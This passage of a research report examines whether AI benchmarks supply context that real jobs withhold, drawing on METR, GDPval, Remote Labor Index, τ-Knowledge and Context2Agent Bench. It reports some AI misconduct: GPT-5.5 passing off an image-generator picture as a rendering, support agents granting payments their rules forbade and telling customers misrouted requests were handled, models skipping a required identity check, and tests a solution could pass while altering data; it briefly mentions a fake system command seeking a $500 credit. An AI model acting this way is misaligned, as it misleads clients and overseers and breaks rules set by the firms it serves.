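| One half of the issue that METR split (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |

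Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The extra time varies much less, from 64 to 93 minutes, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a slower pace of work. If so, a contractor might need only five or six hours for a task that takes a maintainer four. But this is based on only four tasks, and a bigger task would probably require understanding more of the code.

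The contractors' questions also suggest that organizational context was only part of what they lacked. Some didn't know DVC, a tool used in the repository, or had forgotten what bootstrapping (a standard statistical technique) is. Neither is specific to METR, and an outsider who knew both would have been quicker.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same issues to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models had the opposite problem, consistently showing knowledge of the tools and techniques but struggling with the larger context of a real codebase. They failed at the ten-file comments in about 30 attempts, although this was among the easiest jobs for a maintainer.

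This affects how to interpret METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The three models did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a time horizon may correspond better to the work of a person with little context than to that of a person with a lot. So a model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an employee of several years does in an hour.

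They also suggest that the difference may shrink as time horizons grow. New hires begin to finish onboarding after about a month, so an AI that could handle month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as an employee does. But even if it acquired context during one task, whether it could use any of it in the next would depend on what was saved from the session.

### What developers know about their own code

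METR's other study from that period tested AI with people who already had the context. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on nearly all of them. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

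Becker and colleagues think unwritten knowledge of the code probably contributed to this. One developer complained that the AI often behaved like someone new to the project and edited the wrong place. Another said the model lacked the context that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, and that this context was "very hard to give" to it.

But that developer had just explained it to METR in a sentence or two. The knowledge had gone unsaid, but the person who had it could state it when asked. The trouble is more likely that a ten-year-old project has many such lines, and a maintainer remembers the reason for one only when somebody is about to delete it. The full list may therefore be impossible to write in advance, even if each item is easy to state.

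These remarks don't show how much time developers lost to the missing knowledge. The closest evidence is that AI slowed developers down more on types of task they already knew well and could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the study was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. A simpler explanation is that any tool has little room to help an expert who already works fast.

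Sometimes the AI found information about the project that the developer didn't have. One programmer asked how the project tested a certain kind of warning, and the AI found a function for it that the programmer hadn't known about. It could do this because the function was in code it had access to, and it could search more of that code than a person would bother to read.

The 19% figure reflects the tools of early 2025, and METR's later work suggests that it is out of date. A follow-up reported in February (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

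METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but is no stronger. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Such estimates may be unreliable, because developers in the original trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new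 code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

The returning developers presumably still knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. If AI now speeds them up anyway, lacking that knowledge doesn't by itself make the tools useless to experts. The follow-up can't show whether the models now need less of that knowledge or are just better at the rest of the work. In all of these studies, someone who knew the code chose the task, explained it and could reject bad edits, so the results are little evidence of how a model would do without that person.

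### Which human

If a model could write those comments in ten files in half an hour, it would take six times as long as METR's maintainer but only a third as long as the contractor. People could correctly call it either worse or better than a human professional, so to compare them fairly they have to specify which human they mean.

A firm that would otherwise hire a contractor for the job should compare the model with the contractor's 93 minutes, but a firm thinking of doing without the maintainer should use the maintainer's five minutes. Many benchmarks take their human times from outsiders, and give both the outsiders and the model most of the information they need.

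How long the outsider stays also matters. METR's figures are for a contractor's first encounter with the code. A contractor who went on to a second and third issue in the same repository would presumably get faster, having already learned what DVC is and where things are. A model that keeps nothing between sessions would have to relearn the code each time.

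## How benchmarks supply context that jobs do not

Suppose a researcher wants to turn the wholesaler's monthly sales report into a benchmark task. The researcher takes the September spreadsheet and the August report, writes a short instruction and records $2.17 million as the correct total. A colleague tries the task, gets $2.31 million, and objects that nobody outside the firm could know about the Canadian branch. So the researcher adds a sentence telling the solver to leave out shipments to Canada. The task is now fairer, but the solver no longer has to find out about the Canadian branch, which is what made the report hard for a newcomer.

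When a benchmark task comes with all the information it requires, the score measures how well a model works once it has the context. An employer can't learn from the score whether the model would have found that context by itself or would still have it a month later.

In symbols, let $C$ mean that a worker has the context a task requires and $S$ that the worker succeeds. Then

$$P(S) = P(C)\,P(S \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(S \mid \text{not } C)$$

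A benchmark that supplies all the context sets $P(C)$ to 1, so it measures only $P(S \mid C)$. Suppose a model gets the sales report right 90% of the time when it knows the Canadian rule and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Its benchmark score is 90%. If it discovers the rule on the job 30% of the time, its success rate there is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05$, or about 31%. A new hire's $P(C)$ also starts low, but it rises over the first few months.

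A high score on a benchmark that supplies the context is not evidence that the model would fail to find the context on its own, because it never had to look. To show that benchmarks hide such a weakness, researchers have to remove the context, or have an insider judge the work, and see whether models do worse.

### Why test authors write everything down

Test authors have good reasons to give complete instructions. If a model had to ask a colleague about the branch, its score would depend partly on the colleague's answer, and the comparison with other models would be unfair. Authors also want to run the same test on next year's models. Many want to score answers automatically because, as METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains, automatic tests are quick and reusable and need no human reviewer. Automatic scoring needs a fixed answer to check against, and a task has one only if its author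 has settled everything that could change the answer.

Real work often comes without all the context needed to do it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem for programming benchmarks, whose tasks usually come from open-source projects. The people in those projects worked things out in long exchanges, so the problem description, the merged code and its tests don't always match. A model can then fail because it doesn't know what two programmers agreed on in those exchanges. Benchmark designers have to treat this missing context as a fault in the task, although it is a normal part of a job.

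OpenAI's GDPval benchmark screens its tasks thoroughly for missing context. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task, and one of them had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete it with the material provided, so a task that only an insider could do would fail. The benchmark also excludes tasks that involve much tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

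*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* by Brand and Burnham (2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, summarizes one GDPval task. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It must look up certain World Health Organization standards online, make sure the quote meets them, and produce an Excel file.

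Before the model starts, the author has decided that this client should get a quote and that these prices are right. The author has also left out every other file the manufacturer might keep, such as last year's price list. A real account manager might need to know that the firm gave a similar hospital a discount in spring, that the factory is three months behind on one machine, or that the finance director wants to see any quote above a certain amount. None of this can matter in the task, because the author could not expect a stranger to know it. The model still has plenty to do, and without careful work it could easily get the standards wrong.

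The professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of its tasks as well-specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work, and less than 3% as overspecified. This counts somewhat against the idea that benchmarks give models unusually detailed instructions. But the same level of detail can be enough on the job because an employee who has written forty quotes fills the gaps from memory, and enough in GDPval because its reviewers had made sure that a stranger could fill them.

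### Taking some of the context away

In a small experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens. The short versions left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work as worse than with the full prompts, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

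The size of the drop in performance is hard to relate to GDPval's main results because the experiment used an earlier version of the task set. OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the experiment with a newer model.

The three omissions also test different things. The data was still in the files, so a model that didn't find it had failed to search properly. An expert should have the professional knowledge to approach the problem without being told how. The format depends partly on what the client wants, which a model can't find by searching if nobody has written it down. A fall in the overall score could come from any of the three.

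We also don't know how people do with the short prompts. A professional who had never met the client would presumably do worse with them too, at least on the format. So the experiment shows that GPT-5's performance depended on context the author supplied, but not that it depended on that context more than a newly hired expert's would.

Every task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, requires the model to search for information. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the model has to work in a file system that contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, although the APEX-Agents tasks take people only about two hours.

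The messy files may explain only part of the difference, because APEX-Agents also made its tasks harder on purpose. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the harness hurt the models' performance. It gave them 79 tools to manage, many of which merely wrapped ordinary programming tools that the models already knew how to use.

### Code that passes its tests

The other way to look for a hidden deficit is to judge a model's work as an insider would. METR took 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in its trial with experienced developers and gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The projects' own programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue and had written automatic tests for their solutions. The agent, which couldn't see the tests, passed them in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points.

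METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could go into the project without changes. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one. The four that had passed the tests would still need 26 minutes each, about a third of the time it took to do the whole job by hand.

Each submission could have several faults:

| Fault | Submissions that passed the tests (4) | Submissions that failed the tests (11) |
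|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 50% | 64% |

Not much of this looks like missing context. Any programmer knows that a large library needs tests and documentation, and METR had spent hours refining the agent's instructions, mostly on testing and on how to submit the work, so leaving them out was careless. Wordy and fragile code is poor work in any project. Formatting and documentation style are the best candidates for missing context, because each project has its own rules and a newcomer can break one without knowing it, but the agent could read those rules in the repository. METR's staff also checked every issue and concluded that none required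 private knowledge, since all discussion in these projects takes place in public.

The agent's code for one of the 18 tasks has both kinds of fault. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several parts. The issue gives the function's name and its three inputs, and links to a related function. The human programmer counted the characters with a function the library already had. The agent wrote its own routine, as somebody new to the library might. It also made a mistake that knowing the library better wouldn't have prevented. Its code adds one to a count and immediately afterwards checks whether the count is zero, which it never can be.

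The 2025 comparison was small, and METR's staff judged for projects they didn't run. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improves on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

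METR also mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their judgments are quite noisy. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, and the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

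Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were only badly written or ignored the project's standards. METR groups both of these last faults under "code quality", so it is hard to say how many rejections came from missing context about the project. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in this category, though the newer model had no more information about the projects' private conventions than the older one.

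METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. It gave them one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and it thinks better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems. If so, much of the gap in 2025 was an integration problem. Newer models may do better anyway.

Automatic tests can miss errors in content as well as style. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined all 25 public tasks in one part of the programming benchmark APEX-SWE. In one task, the model must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so a script that uploaded invented users would pass. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the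 25 tasks, a solution could alter the source data and still pass every test.

So a benchmark can overstate a model's usefulness by supplying the context or by checking only part of the result. METR's comparisons are good evidence that partial checking has this effect, but much weaker evidence about supplied context, because nearly all the context for open-source projects is public.

### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

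The best evidence that models are improving at work people have paid for comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). If benchmarks hid a serious deficit, one might expect models to stay bad at such work. The index contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

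In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model's score as 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

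Some of the rise came from better tooling. Brand and Burnham note that the agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and supplying more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work as a demanding client would, until it found nothing more to criticize or the budget ran out. But tooling was probably the smaller part, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of upgrades to the time limit and software.

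Human judges also make the result more convincing. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automatic judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, the client asked for a rendering of a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead of rendering it. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice this.

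These were real projects, and a model that can do two in five of them is useful to many clients. But a freelance project suits a worker with no history at the firm. Each project in the index consists of a brief and a folder of files. The professional who did the work provided both, so that they would contain enough to finish it. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people. Brand and Burnham consider such self-contained tasks more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because a freelancer normally has much less context than an employee.

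In one project, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The client supplies a photograph and a table of measurements, so a jeweler who has never met them can start at once. Another project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. That sounds closer to the work of Patel's video editor, but the freelancer makes only one video and doesn't need to know how an audience responded to the previous fifty.

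In 2025, the best agent failed at 97.5% of the index's projects, even though they came with enough context from the start. Missing organizational context can't explain those failures, so the models must have lacked skill, tools or time. This supports Greenblatt's view that something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

By the same reasoning, context matters more now. When $P(S \mid C)$ was 2.5%, a firm that gave a model perfect context for this kind of work could hope for success 2.5% of the time. Now that $P(S \mid C)$ is 41.3%, the firm has far more to gain from supplying that context.

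### The parts of a job that tests leave out

Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much more than others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) looked at 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match tasks to a US government catalog of occupations and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

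Most of the benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, although people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal ones on a computer. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. They largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

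Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the pattern, because benchmark authors prefer work that is easy to specify and check. If so, benchmarks are most common where missing context does the least harm. Programmers keep their code, their discussions and often their reasons in files that a model can read, but a manager's decision about which customer to prioritize may depend on a promise that somebody made over lunch and never wrote down.

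The absence of other people matters especially for unwritten rules like the wholesaler's, which a worker learns most easily by asking. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't let a model ask such questions, so their scores don't reflect whether it knows when to ask.

Hua and colleagues look at what remains of a job once an author has turned it into a task. They point out that writing a grant assessment from a prepared set of documents differs from writing it with access to the whole archive, because somebody has already chosen the evidence. An author who specifies the report's format has made another decision that would normally be part of the work. They want every benchmark to come with a record of what materials and tools it supplies, what role the model plays and where in the work the task starts. For the wholesaler's report, such a record would show that the task starts after somebody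 has explained the Canadian rule.

Benchmark tasks usually leave out the beginning and end of the work. An employee notices that something needs doing, finds out what it involves, and later hears whether it was useful. In all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compared, the model gets one instruction and submits one result, and the task isn't tied to any company's policies or strategy. They expect that even if models scored very high, professionals would delegate work to AI and check it rather than be replaced outright.

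Two tests from late 2026 required models to find some of the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and left them to gather the context. They judged the results by the standard they expect from colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

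That is a good result for models working to an insider's standard, and it makes the deficit look smaller than GDPval's short prompts suggested. But the 65% is the share of criteria met, not of tasks completed, and a research plan that meets two-thirds of its criteria may still need a colleague to finish it.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests models in a simulated company. Each of its 56 nine-hour workdays includes nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The model has to keep up with routine duties, respond to new events, and advance a project that includes steps only its colleagues can do. It passes a day only if it completes everything required and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31. Of the 18 models tested, 13 passed fewer than a fifth of the days.

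The best model can therefore often find and use context across a company, at least when a handbook contains the procedures and colleagues are available to help. Most other models' low scores suggest that this ability is recent. However, an ORGWorld company exists for only one day, so a model that learns which colleague answers quickly cannot use that knowledge on later days.

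## Whether models succeed when the missing context is supplied

A model that fails one of ORGWorld's simulated days may never have found the right procedure, or may have found it and applied it wrongly. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by comparing how the same model does on the same tasks when it has to search for the information it needs and when they put the relevant documents in its context window at the start.

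The search condition measures $P(S)$, the overall chance of success, and the supplied condition measures $P(S \mid C)$, the chance of success with the context in hand. The rise from one to the other,

$$P(S \mid C) - P(S)$$

is the cost of not finding the context. The failures that remain, $1 - P(S \mid C)$, need some other explanation.

### A bank with 698 documents

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on customer service at an invented bank. The bank has 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, covering its products, internal procedures and the tools its agents can use. In each of 97 tasks, the model talks to a customer played by another model and makes changes in the bank's database. It passes only if the database ends up exactly right. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The model can discover 51 of the tools only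 by reading about them in the documents.

One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many models handle the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

For the supplied condition, Shi and colleagues listed the smallest set of documents each task requires. Two reviewers who had not written the task checked that the set was complete and worked through at least one solution. A missing document is therefore unlikely to be the reason if a model fails with the set in its context window.

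The search scores below are for whichever search method suited each model best. All figures are percentages of tasks passed on a single attempt.

| Model | Searching | Documents supplied | Rise | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.52 | 32.73 | 7.21 | 67.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74 | 39.69 | 14.95 | 60.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42 | 33.76 | 11.34 | 66.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62 | 36.34 | 15.72 | 63.66 |
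| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72 | 33.25 | 17.53 | 66.75 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.37 | 15.72 | 3.35 | 84.28 |

Opus 4.5 fails 75% of the time when it has to search for the documents, and supplying them removes about a fifth of those failures. With high reasoning, supplying the documents removes about a tenth of GPT-5.2's failures.

People often quote these results in a shorter form. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which tests whether a memory store helps on the same tasks, puts frontier models at around 25% when they search and the best models at about 40% with the right documents. Both figures are correct, but the 25% is for GPT-5.2 and the 40% is for Opus 4.5. The difference between them is about 14 points, which is close to Opus 4.5's gain from having the right documents but twice GPT-5.2's.

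The two models also reach nearly the same search score in different ways. With no documents at all, models passed only about 2% of tasks. If we use that for $P(S \mid \text{not } C)$, GPT-5.2's scores imply

$$0.2552 = P(C) \times 0.3273 + (1 - P(C)) \times 0.02$$

and so $P(C) \approx 0.77$. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives 0.60. GPT-5.2 seems to have been better at finding the context and Opus 4.5 at using it. This is only a rough estimate, because a model often finds some of a task's documents and misses others.

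Opus 4.5 still failed about 60% of the tasks, but it may have made most of the individual changes correctly. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, point out that the median task requires eight correct changes to the database. A model that got each change right 89% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 39% of such tasks. Opus 4.5's average score with the documents was 39.69%, but it passed only 26.80% of tasks on all four attempts, so it sometimes passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another with the same documents.

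### Searching models overtake the old ceiling

These results are from March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, reported in a May update, *τ-knowledge*, that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks when it could choose how to search. That is almost as many as Opus 4.5 had passed when given the right documents. GPT-5.5 also needed 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Sierra found that the strongest models search again when the customer brings up something new, while the weakest search once at the start and rely on what they found.

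The latest scores are higher still. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. *Best AI model for support tickets in 2026* (Kira, 2026), a blog post from the support-software company eesel, reports 55.2% for Qwen3.8 Max, copied from Sierra's own August leaderboard. Kira says Sierra re-graded the banking tasks in July and does not consider earlier scores comparable. Some of the apparent progress since May may therefore come from the change in grading.

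The full subtraction can't be repeated for these models because neither leaderboard lists their scores with the documents supplied. Qwen3.8 Max scores 51.3%, so supplying the documents could add at most 48.7 points. If supplying them removed a fifth of the failures, as it did for Opus 4.5, the score would rise to about 61%. That fraction might be higher or lower for newer models, since they search better but also make better use of what they find.

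Lim and colleagues report one later result with the documents supplied. DeepSeek v4 Pro, with some extra written instructions, passed 48.4% of tasks in one run and 45.1% in another. A different model played the customer, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the March results. But DeepSeek's documents were no better than those Opus 4.5 had received, which suggests that the 40% was a limit of the models at the time.

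Kira's post also shows how easily people blame missing context for too much. Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% on the bank benchmark and 92.3% on a telecom benchmark from the same family, where it gets the information it needs by calling tools. Kira says the 68-point difference was "decided entirely by how the knowledge was stored" and advises support teams to fix their documentation first. But Shi and colleagues had already tested Opus 4.5 without requiring it to search the bank's documents, and its score rose by 15 points. The other 53 points must come from something else, such as how complicated the bank's rules are.

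### Support agents that already held the rule

At a company, someone has to turn the documents into a working support agent and update it whenever a policy changes. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, November 2026) tested that whole process on 668 support tickets. A "builder" model reads a company's documents and internal chats and writes a support agent, which then handles tickets from simulated customers.

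Most of the tickets belong to two invented companies, an AI provider with a few dozen documents and an airline with more than 10,000. Both companies' policies change over six stages, and the builder has to update its agent at each one. The remaining 67 tickets test the effect of different flaws in the documents. Seven models served as builders, but every finished support agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between the agents come from what each builder made.

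When the support agent failed a ticket, Devanathan and colleagues usually found the rule it needed in its files. With the smaller collections of documents, most failures were mistakes in applying the rules, such as closing a ticket too early or filling in a default value instead of asking. At the airline, the agent lacked the rule in about a third of the failures, never got the necessary details from the customer in another third, and had both but made a mistake in the rest.

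This is somewhat weaker evidence of misuse than it sounds, because a rule counted as held if it was anywhere in the agent's files, even if the agent never opened the file containing it while handling the ticket. Agents that searched the airline's original files had almost no missing-rule failures because every document was still on disk. On the other hand, if a rule was absent, the failure was blamed on the missing rule even if the agent would have made a mistake with it.

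Sometimes the agents had a rule in their files and didn't follow it. When customers who didn't qualify for a payment politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid, despite having the rule against it. But none of them paid the customer whose message contained a fake system command to issue a $500 credit. The model had evidently learned to resist obvious tricks but not ordinary requests to bend the rules.

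Undocumented policies caused the largest drop in scores of any flaw in the documents. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the decisive clauses from two rules, so the correct response was to leave a field blank or pass the ticket to a person. The builders' scores fell by a median of 15 percentage points. One of the deleted clauses named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket about such exports. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in an old note marked as no longer applicable, and told customers that the right people had the requests.

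The agents lacked context here, but a careful new hire would have lacked it too and could have asked a supervisor. Supplying the clause would fix these tickets but wouldn't help with the next gap in the documents.

Devanathan and colleagues work for Observe.AI and New Measure, two customer-service AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in how firms build support agents. They have released the tickets, agents and conversations for others to check. They ran each configuration only once, and a model other than GPT-5.6 Sol might make fewer mistakes with the rules it has.

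### Invented laws and messy group chats

Two other benchmarks require no search because the prompt contains everything the model needs. One is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where "CL" stands for context learning, which means learning something new from the prompt and applying it. It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, in which Asawa and colleagues measure improvement from one task to the next.

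Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of them. With the context, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

In one task, a user asks for a program to fly hazardous cargo by drone in gusting wind and insists on a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But its safe alternative left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual requires, and the drone's number and destination, which the user had given.

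A solution has to meet every requirement on the graders' list, and the average list has 16.6. A model that met each one 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so a low score doesn't mean the model learned little from the context. The requirements seem fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items in its specifications for these tasks back to the task or context, most of them to explicit statements. It also tested twelve methods meant to help models learn from a context, but they did little better than putting the whole context in the prompt.

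*CL-bench Life* (2026) gives models the kind of records people accumulate in everyday life, such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. In one of its 405 tasks, the model reads a long chat about a book club dinner and must work out the final date, place and organizer. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of tasks, and the average across ten models was 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused one person with another.

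These scores date from February and April 2026. Current models would probably do better, given how much the banking scores have risen, but the tests still show that having the information in the context window can help only a little. An office's email archive is probably more like the book club's chat than like a drone manual.

### Why a model fails with the answer in front of it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed solutions by type of error, and many had more than one. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% to 66% involved misapplying it. Better models ignored less, but all the models misapplied context in about the same share of their failures. These error types don't explain why a model ignores or misapplies what it has read.

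Irrelevant text is one cause with good experimental support. Shi and colleagues also put all 698 of the bank's documents into the prompt, so the model had every document it needed without searching. The best scores, from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were only about 12%, whereas both models scored about 33% when given only the necessary documents. Part of the rise in the earlier table may therefore come from removing other documents, so the rise probably overstates how much failing to find the right ones lowers scores.

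Input length alone doesn't explain all of the models' failures. In CL-bench, every model solved fewer tasks as the input got longer, and Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. But the longer contexts may also have been harder to understand, and *CL-bench Life* found no strong link between length and success.

Conflicting rules can also mislead a model, particularly when old versions remain beside new ones. Agents at the airline resolved about six in ten tickets when they had every rule they needed. Their success rate on those tickets fell from about seven in ten to roughly one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated, though the tickets with many outdated versions may have been harder in other ways. In a smaller collection, adding contradictory pages did no harm as long as they were clearly dated or marked as drafts. Devanathan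 and colleagues acknowledge that contradictions in real company documents often lack such marks.

Rewriting the documents as short, linked notes and correcting those notes at each policy change helped, because this removed the old version of the policy. Agents that worked from the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that worked from rewritten material.

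A model may also follow what it learned in training when the document contradicts it. Suppose the wholesaler counts a sale only when the customer pays. Most accounting in the model's training material would count it on delivery, so the model might read the firm's rule and still use the delivery date. Dou and colleagues altered some real facts and definitions to create such conflicts. But their error categories can't show how often models relied on training instead of the document, because an answer based on old knowledge and a simple oversight would both count as ignoring the context.

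Finally, a model may fail to ask for information that only another person has. In Context2Agent Bench, many tickets come in pairs that open with the same message but differ in facts the customer reveals only later. An agent that guesses will get at least one of the pair wrong. The agents resolved about 66% of tickets from cooperative customers, but less than half that share when customers first gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. By then, the agent had often made a payment or closed the ticket.

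Shi and colleagues found similar behavior at the bank. When a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many models assumed this meant credit cards and never checked the other accounts. The researchers attribute about 23% of all failures to unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching. That figure covers every test condition and is approximate because it relies on a language model's explanations of the failures.

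### How much "missing context" explains

For the five models that used high reasoning on the banking tasks, supplying the right documents removed between 10% and 21% of failures. It would be misleading to attribute the other four-fifths or more to missing context. At Context2Agent's airline, roughly a third of failures involved a company rule that the agent didn't have, or about two-thirds if we also count details that the agent never got from the customer. A new hire would also have to ask for those details, which aren't organizational context that a worker builds up over months.

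Missing context probably causes a larger share of failures in real workplaces than in these tests, because the tests mostly concern written rules. The wholesaler's model could have searched every folder in September without finding the rule about Canadian shipments. Researchers can't put tacit knowledge into a prompt to see how much it would help, so the comparison can't measure how many failures its absence causes.

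Lim and colleagues gave five fairly lightweight models written instructions on how to handle the bank's requests. The instructions tended to help when the models had to search for documents, but when the right documents were already supplied, they made no difference or did harm for four of the five models. A firm that treats every mistake as missing context and responds by adding more guidance could therefore make some models worse.

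Lim and colleagues found that models sometimes skipped the identity check that the bank requires before any change to an account. They then built this requirement into the tools that make the changes, so that no change could go through without the check. None of the 467 changes in that test was unauthorized, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

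## How learning from experience is measured and what the tests show

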